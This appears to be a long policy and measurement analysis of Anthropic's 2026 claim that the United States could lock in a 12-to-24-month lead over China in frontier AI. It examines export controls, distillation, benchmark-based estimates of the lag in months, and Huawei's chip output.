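# Can the United States lock in a lead in frontier AI? The mechanisms and the scenarios for 2028

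## The lock-in claim and the two 2028 scenarios

Almost all the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are American or Chinese. American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are ahead of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance, and people usually measure the gap in months. On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper on how large that gap could become. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the United States and its allies act soon. If they do not, the company expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind in 2028, by which time it thinks AI will have begun to transform economies and armies.

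### Leads, chips and controls

A lead in months is the time between when one country reaches a level of capability and when another does. At any given moment, it can be measured looking backward or forward. Suppose that in January 2028 the best Chinese model can do what the best American model could do in July 2027. China's backward-looking lag is then six months. Its forward-looking lag is the time it will take to match the American model of January 2028, which nobody can know until it does. The two lags are equal while the lead holds steady, and the forward-looking lag is larger when the lead is growing.

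Anthropic uses both the backward-looking and the forward-looking measure. Its estimate of the American lead in May 2026, "at least several months", is backward-looking. Its scenario for 2028 in which China matches that year's American advances only in 2029 or 2030 is forward-looking. Comparing "several months" with "12 to 24" therefore mixes two measures, and when the lead is growing, the forward-looking one always gives the larger number. Months also measure time rather than ability, so if AI progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead covers twice as much progress.

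Most of the argument depends on compute, the processing power of AI chips. Companies use it to train models, run the experiments that lead to better ones, and serve users. A company with better methods gets more from the same chips, so researchers also talk about effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. American companies such as Nvidia design the best AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

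Export controls are the US and allied rules that restrict sales of these chips, and of chipmaking equipment, to China. The chip rules limit what Chinese companies can buy now, and the equipment rules limit what China can make later. Both sets of rules have gaps. Smugglers carry chips into China, and Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad, which is known as remote access. They can rent them because US export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic's paper appeared.

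A company that is short of chips can also learn from a rival's model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but it is unauthorised when the stronger model's owner forbids it. With an open-weight model, nobody needs permission because the developer has published the trained parameters. Anyone can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards.

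### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese companies have world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but argues that they lack compute and the revenue and capital to pay for it. According to one analysis it cites, Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4% of Nvidia's total processing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimates that the United States would have access to roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions.

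With such a severe shortage, one would expect Chinese models to be further behind than they are. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap to evasion. It cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China, and a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on controlled American chips in Southeast Asia. It also accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* recounts that in February the company had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million interactions with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts.

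Anthropic next argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". Better methods come from experiments, and experiments consume compute, so the side with more chips should also discover more of the methods that use chips efficiently. Automated AI research, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, would strengthen this effect because the side with the best models would have the best help in building their successors. Anthropic also answers two common objections. The first is that controls will push China into building its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing began spending heavily on chips years before the controls and remains far behind. The second is that scarcity will make Chinese labs more inventive. Anthropic replies that their inventions have so far not made up for the missing chips.

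The same loop explains why 2026 should be the decisive year. In April Anthropic had given selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks by itself. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic took the model as a sign that progress was accelerating and that policy had little time to take effect. Politics also mattered. The Decoder noted that the paper came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip licences and access to cloud computing.

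Anthropic sees the two countries competing on four fronts, the most important of which is model capability, which it calls intelligence. The others are domestic adoption (how well businesses and government use AI), global distribution (whose chips and models the rest of the world uses) and resilience (whether a country stays politically stable through the economic upheaval). The company says little about resilience. It also objects to the word "race", arguing that the contest has no finish line after which one side has won for good. That objection is slightly at odds with the talk of locking in a lead.

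Anthropic asks for three kinds of policy:

- Close the gaps in the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, including smuggling and remote access, and give the enforcing agencies more money. Less compute in China would also hamper distillation, which itself needs a minimum of chips.
- Deter unauthorised distillation, for instance with a law that makes it plainly illegal and with rules that let American companies share intelligence about it with each other and with the government.
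- Promote exports of American AI. The phrase "locking in" returns at this point, applied to infrastructure: a country that has built on American chips and models gives Chinese suppliers less of a foothold.

### The two futures

In the scenario Anthropic wants, Washington has done all this by 2028. Chinese chipmakers are still years behind, partly because they cannot get advanced tools or servicing for them, and new American and allied factories are widening the gap. Well-funded enforcement hinders both smugglers and remote users. US models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and every lab at the frontier is American. When one of these labs makes a leap comparable to Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to write the rules.

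American AI then becomes the backbone of the world economy, and Chinese companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. Defenders use advanced models to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks, which makes it harder for Chinese hackers to get in and stay in. The size of the American advantage deters aggression and attracts allies and scientific talent, which add to the advantage. Beijing has more reason to cooperate on AI governance and trade when it faces a rival this strong.

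In the other scenario, Chinese labs reach near-parity, with models a few months behind American ones, because they have more access to American technology. Chinese chipmaking is weak in both scenarios, so this outcome does not depend on a breakthrough in chips. Chinese labs continue to distill American models and also use them as research assistants. Chinese companies still rent chips overseas, Washington has loosened its chip controls, and the equipment rules are poorly enforced.

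China then gains its advantage by putting AI to use faster. Under a state programme called "AI+", its companies and government agencies adopt slightly inferior models faster than their American counterparts adopt better ones, and economic and military power shifts towards China. Abroad, Huawei and Alibaba build data centres in many countries, especially poorer ones, and fill them with older Chinese chips. China can spare these chips because it serves its home market with American ones that it has bought under licence, smuggled or rented. The models it offers abroad are second-tier but cheap, and customers can run them on their own premises. Beijing gains influence over the countries that depend on them. Meanwhile, Chinese military hackers have broken into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, and democracies get no security advantage from having developed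 the technology first.

In its introduction to the paper, Anthropic warns that Chinese companies might overtake America, but in the scenario itself they are still a few months behind. Neither scenario covers the outcomes between them, such as an American lead of eight or ten months.

### Three claims inside "lock in"

The claim that the United States can lock in a lead combines three claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false.

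One part of the claim is that American models can go from several months ahead to 12 or 24 months ahead by 2028. Anthropic says only that this "may be possible". Judging it requires estimating the present lead, how much of that lead comes from chips, and how much Chinese labs would slow down under stricter enforcement in the less than two years that remained.

Another claim is that the lead will persist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was once more careful about this. In a January 2025 essay, which ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes, he wrote that a China without millions of chips would leave the world unipolar "(at least temporarily)". Anthropic's May 2026 paper instead describes a "durable lead". A lead is durable if it does not shrink when the follower imitates, buys, rents or steals what the leader has. Anthropic expects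 this because compute leads to better methods in a loop, and because a lead wins allies who then strengthen it. Yet the company also warns that America will lose its advantage if it hands the technology to competitors, so the lead depends on controls that every future Congress and president would have to maintain. The paper switches between this weaker kind of lead, which lasts only while officials enforce the rules, and one that grows by itself.

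The remaining claim is that the lead will produce the promised results of time to set norms, safer development, security in cyberspace and leverage over Beijing. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions Amodei about a later essay, asking which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a marginal advantage in a model becomes military domination. Anthropic concedes that faster adoption could let China overcome a deficit in model intelligence, so by the company's own account even a large lead does not guarantee these results.

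Gaining some of the benefits would also use up part of the lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, in 2025 that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of that time making its systems safe. The lead need not be permanent for this, but the country must have it at the right moment and be willing to use it this way.

### Reception

The most detailed early rebuttal came about two weeks later from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, disputes seven assumptions. Ding pointed out that Amodei's January 2025 essay had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date had since slipped to 2028. He argued that two years is the wrong timeframe because electricity and other general-purpose technologies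 took decades to change economies and armies, and that the drawbacks of export controls matter more over a longer period. He doubted that China would adopt AI faster, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He also rejected the choice between only two futures and was not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer.

*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a staff report in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, called the paper closer to lobbying than to independent research and said Anthropic stood to gain from it. The company could disparage Chinese rivals as dependent on American chips and models, use Washington to weaken them, and sell more abroad if the US government promoted American AI. The report added that Claude costs dozens of times as much to use as DeepSeek's models, so cheap Chinese competition directly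 threatens Anthropic's business.

Some American critics and Chinese engineers share Beijing's suspicion of Anthropic's position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, the American critic Karpf (2026) observed that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translated a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wanted frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone and especially did not want Anthropic to control it.

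Anthropic defends the policies on security and safety grounds. It argues that powerful AI could let an authoritarian government carry out surveillance and repression without the human enforcers it has always needed, and could shift the military balance. It also argues that near-parity would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, while a large lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with Chinese experts, which the company says it supports. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, cited a restriction the company had placed on the use of its models that September as evidence that it puts security before sales. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic still has a conflict of interest, because the policies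 would help its business whatever its motives, but that alone does not make its forecast wrong.

Anthropic's position on the speed of AI development has changed since May. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and safety work could not keep up. His position on China did not change. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that in the same essay Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Amodei hoped a coordinated slowdown would allow more time for safety work without the United States losing its lead.

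## Measuring the American lead

In 2026, estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones ranged from a few weeks to nine months. The gap changed during the year, but much of the disagreement arose because people used different tests and different methods of converting scores into time.

### From test scores to months

Evaluators compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Benchmark results are percentages, so to measure a lag in months, an evaluator combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, then finds the release date of the first American model to reach the best Chinese model's current score.

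The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this in spring 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a new open-weight model. CAISI (2026) adapted item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

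p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. Each score has a margin of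 error of 28 points, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 10 to 16.

V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI reported a lag of eight months. GPT-5.5's score barely affects that number, because CAISI measures the lag from the release of an earlier model with a similar score.

### Public and private tests

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old. On the other set of tests, it was eight months behind.

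CAISI's set covers five domains: cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On familiar public benchmarks the two models were close. GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and V4 Pro scored 90%. In one mathematics competition they tied at 96%. V4 Pro fell far behind on three others:

- 32% against 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI assembled
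- 44% against 78% on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language
- 46% against 79% on a non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning

A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* pointed out that two of the widest gaps were on CAISI's own tests. The commenter took this as a sign that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks, but added that a less charitable reader could conclude that American models do best on tests only the American government can run. Tests of agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) are also easy to get wrong, and an evaluator may look harder for faults in the set-up when its own country's models do badly.

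Keeping tests private matters because a company that can see the questions can train its model on them or on close imitations, which raises the model's score faster than its ability. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. One of the three tests with wide gaps, ARC-AGI-2, belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, not the government. The best outside check comes from the research group Epoch AI, which scored V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0 on its own capability index, in line with CAISI's finding that the two models match.

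CAISI's weighting deserves more scrutiny than its secrecy. It weighted each domain equally, so a single hacking benchmark counts as much as three mathematics competitions combined. Of the nine benchmarks it listed for V4 Pro, the three with wide gaps make up half the total weight. An evaluator who gave more weight to science and mathematics would have found a shorter lag.

V4 Pro may also not have been China's best model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before it, scored 151.0 on Epoch's index. American models had passed that level only five to six months earlier.

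### Kimi K3 and the two kinds of lag

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a much larger model, and several commentators concluded that the American lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. K3 ranked first in Arena's front-end coding category, which covers building web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, he argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind. In *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen put the new gap at "a matter of weeks".

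The Intelligence Index, a widely used weighted average of several benchmarks published by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), supports that. Fable 5 then had 60 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and K3 57. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used the index to estimate K3's lag in months. K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days older. The lag was therefore between 1.2 and 1.6 months, or about 1.5 by interpolation.

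The same calculation gives a lag three times as long on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Like CAISI, Epoch uses item response theory, but it also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. scaling01 had only a preliminary score, but Epoch's score of 157.3, from its data of 1 September, still falls between those models' scores. The score's 90% confidence interval is 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores are exact, that range corresponds to a lag of just under four to just over seven months.

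The two indexes differ because K3 was much better at some tasks than at others. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and coding was K3's strength. K3 was far behind in mathematics. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. K3 was also well behind in a joint British and American test of cyber operations, a field CAISI covers.

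Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought it was at least four months behind and guessed six. He also quoted Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3 was about eight months behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and had partly caught up in later stages. Fedasiuk's title was right about some kinds of coding, but a lag of four to six months fits the evidence better for general capability.

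These lags are all backward-looking, whereas the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's scenario is forward-looking. For a comparable number, scaling01 estimated when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Epoch had not scored the model, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures to an ECI of about 161. If Chinese progress stays on trend, a Chinese model will reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. Moonshot and Z.ai are improving faster, and if each stays on its own trend, they will reach 161 in late December 2026, just under nine months after Mythos Preview.

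Chinese models have already passed some older American models on Epoch's scores. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, and K3 passed GPT-5.2 Pro after seven months. A lag of nine to 11 months for Mythos Preview would be somewhat longer, but still shorter than the 12 months at the low end of Anthropic's range.

On 1 September, K3 still had the highest ECI score of any Chinese model, so no Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview by then. Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax have since released new flagship models, but no evaluator is known to have placed any of them at that level by early December, eight months after Mythos Preview appeared. At that point, scaling01's earliest forecast date was still two weeks away.

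### The lag since 2023

Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI compared models released through December 2025 and found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The table below uses scaling01's method and Epoch's scores of 1 September 2026. It lists several Chinese models that were China's best at release, the American record-holders just below and just above each one, and the gap to the American leader on the day of release.

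| Chinese model | Released | ECI | American models it falls between | Lag in months | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | below GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | at least 13.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini (Sep 2024) and o1 (Dec 2024) | 1.1–4.3 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) and o3 (Apr 2025) | 6.7–7.2 | 4.2 |
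| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro (Jun 2025) and GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 5.7–7.6 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro (Oct 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | 5.0–6.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) and GPT-5.2 Pro (Dec 2025) | 5.2–6.0 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex (Feb 2026) and GPT-5.4 Pro (Mar 2026) | 4.4–5.3 | 5.2 |

The United States has led by more than a year only in the era of GPT-4. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year from March 2023. No model since has stayed on top for four months. OpenAI then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and within months DeepSeek had a competitive one, R1.

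In mid-2025, Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put the lead at under three months, down from more than a year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who estimated that the gap had shrunk from two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough to two or three months after it. On the ECI, the lag then grew again, to about seven months by November 2025. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking that month and likewise found it the best Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones.

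Between November 2025 and July 2026, the lag fell from about seven months to about five. The narrowing looks real because it appears across several models on one scale, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in any single score. Measured in points, the gap doubled to about eight by May before K3 reduced it to five, so it did not shrink over the period as a whole.

The American lead can shrink in months while growing in points because American progress sped up. The American record on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year over the two years since reasoning models appeared. From October 2025 to April 2026, it rose by more than 11 points in six and a half months, a rate of more than 20 points a year.

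Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models shows the same effect. It found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take about seven months. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so people often use this gap to estimate the national one, though the estimate is imperfect because some Chinese flagship models are closed.

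Every figure in the table gives the lag on the day of a Chinese release, when it is at its lowest. The lag then grows by a month every month until a Chinese model sets a new record. K3 was about five months behind in July and six to seven months behind on 1 September, when it was still the best Chinese model on the index. The lead will therefore be smaller if measured just after a big Chinese release than just before it.

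### Percentage gaps

News reports often give the American lead as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which China Daily cites, found that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and that the gap had "effectively closed". According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

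The size of a score gap depends on how hard the test is, so a 3% gap cannot be converted into weeks or months without more information. For example, given the 12.5-fold difference in odds between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 is 48 percentage points ahead on tasks that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, but less than five points ahead on tasks that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, because scores cannot exceed 100%. The difference in ability is the same in both cases. As models improve, an unchanged benchmark becomes easy for all of them, and the gap shrinks even if the follower is not catching up.

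Percentage gaps also depend on where a scale starts. K3's ECI is 3.2% below Fable 5's, but the ECI has no natural zero. As the website Globaia explains, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, K3 would be 8.2% behind, with the same ability and the same lag in months.

Stanford's figure shows how misleading it can be to convert a percentage gap into months. In mid-March 2026, when Stanford put the gap at 2.7%, the best Chinese model on the ECI was at a level that American models had passed at least seven months earlier. Stanford also found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top since early 2025, whereas an American model led the ECI throughout. Bloomberg's series is better evidence of whether the gap is growing or shrinking than of how large it is. It fell in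 the same summer as the ECI lag, but it doesn't show how many months a 3% gap represents.

### The wider gap in the autumn

The Chinese companies had lost ground by autumn. The Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) that K3 had dropped from third place on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. On 27 October, the gap between the best American model and the best open-weight one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12.

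That jump was entirely due to a change in the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced version 4.3 with version 5, on which the leading American model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 and K3.1 Pro scored 46. The company had already revised the index several times that year. In June it gave agent tasks more weight, and in September it dropped GPQA-Diamond, on which the best models had almost nothing left to gain, and added private tests to prevent gaming. In version 5, tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the total.

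A harder test spreads models' scores further apart. CritPt, one of the new components, is a set of 40 research-level physics problems. Its makers removed 30 of the original 70 because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of the remaining problems and K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models had also solved the 30 removed problems, the gap on the full set would have been about 15 points.

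So the old index probably understated the gap. K3.1 Pro's weakest results were on long scientific tasks and expert questions. It scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where models do research on a computer, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test of agents, K3.1 Pro scored 67%, higher than any other model. The measured gap still depends heavily on which skills the index includes, and version 5 includes more of the skills Chinese models are weak at.

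Measures of the American lead can differ widely. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the United States and China at a record low of 3%. In October, an updated version of the model scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's new index, 45% below the leader.

The index stayed the same after 27 October, so later scores can be compared directly. The Chinese technology site Huxiu compared them on 8 December in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("Chinese models all drop out of the top ten: has the AI gap with America widened again?"). Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the American record from 58 to 65. The best Chinese score had risen from 46 to 47, and MiniMax's new M4 only matched K3.1 Pro. The gap had therefore grown from 12 points to 18 in six weeks. Huxiu also noted that the gap had been only 4 points in January, but most of the increase since then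 came with the new tests, because the gap was still 3 points on the old index in late October. Only the 6-point increase after 27 October clearly came from the models.

Those 6 points are hard to convert into months because there is no record of when American models first reached 47 on version 5 of the index. Artificial Analysis rescored only the newest models for that version, as Globaia noted when it stopped using the index for its own chart. Artificial Analysis has started a separate Progress Index, described in its *AI Trends*, that uses item response theory to track countries over time on one scale.

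A backward-looking lag would also miss the American jump, since Fable 5.2 did not change the date on which American models had passed 47 points. Only the forward-looking lag would capture it. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. That would be nearly twice K3's lag in July, but only slightly more than the eight months that CAISI had found for V4 Pro in spring.

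### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use models that evaluators can access, and American companies do not release everything they have. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, to a small number of companies. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty about releasing them, and thought the lead might be another month longer than it appears because safety testing is more thorough in America.

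Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Anthropic's employees had a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The first publicly available model to score above 161 on the ECI was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. If the February version was already as good as the one Anthropic announced, which is not certain, the American frontier reached that level two months before any public model did. The correction to K3's backward-looking lag is much smaller. Including Mythos Preview from February would raise the lower end of the range from 4.4 months to 4.7, because public American models passed K3's level soon afterwards.

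Chinese companies also have unreleased models, which shorten the true lag. The public figures understate the American lead only to the extent that American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release a finished model. thezvi believed that American companies do wait longer, and that DeepSeek looked closer to the frontier in early 2025 than it was because it released R1 as soon as it could.

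## From more chips to a lead in months

American AI companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, and Anthropic expects this advantage to produce most of the 12-to-24-month lead. How many months it adds depends on how companies use their chips and how fast the field is moving.

### What compute buys

A company needs the most compute in one place when it trains a flagship model, which takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. It also needs chips to run experiments before that training and to serve customers afterward. An agent that works for hours uses far more compute than a chatbot that answers one question.

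A shortage of chips affects these uses unequally. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build a flagship product, but in smaller numbers and at a higher cost. Likewise, a Chinese lab can come close to the frontier by putting most of its chips into a single training run, but this leaves fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers. One Chinese model near the frontier is therefore weak evidence that export controls have failed.

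### Why China makes so few AI chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside them in stacks and feeds them data. China has trouble making both.

Lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, limits China's production of logic chips. The finest circuits need ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which export controls keep out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints each fine layer in several passes, which is slower and costs more. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep a twofold lead through 2030.

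Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the yield (the share of dies that work) is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and this year's Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, the smaller size would double the yield, from 18% to 35%. But the 950 does only about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

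For now, memory is the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only just begun to produce HBM in quantity. Huawei has relied on Korean memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

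Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Only about 240,000 of them will use Chinese HBM, and another 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The remaining 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, which suits them mainly to the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the input.

### The 4% and the 11-to-1 estimates

Anthropic cites figures that put Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's total processing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These match the figures in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company would make by the performance per chip listed in its roadmap. He assumed Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips in 2026 and about 10 million in 2027.

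He worked out two cases for Huawei. Anthropic's percentages come from the high one, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many, and its share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic presented the high case as a plain forecast, which made Huawei look stronger and so did not help Anthropic's argument.

Epoch reached nearly the same result in September 2026 using a different method. It estimated how many chips Huawei's memory supply would allow, then converted Huawei's and Nvidia's output into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. Huawei's output was 880,000 and Nvidia's was 23 million, so Huawei's share is just under 4%, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its share would be about 1% in 2028. The Institute for Progress, a Washington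 think tank, expects Huawei to make 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026, as Feith reports for the Hudson Institute.

All these percentages compare one year's chip production, but a lab trains on whatever chips it can use, including old, imported and rented ones. Anthropic's other number, an American advantage of roughly 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its restrictions, compares the compute each side can use. Anthropic credits it only to "one study" and gives no method, so the best available check is to compare it with other estimates.

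Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, thought the ratio was already between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April. If they are right, 11 to 1 is roughly the existing advantage, and tighter controls would preserve rather than increase it.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found a smaller gap. Its analyst added up the chips China had made, bought, smuggled and rented, and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies made less than a third of this, and chips rented abroad made up the largest share. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese models arrived at almost the same total. Since chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, the rest of the world had about six times as much compute as China. The American advantage was slightly smaller, because some of those chips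 belonged to neither country.

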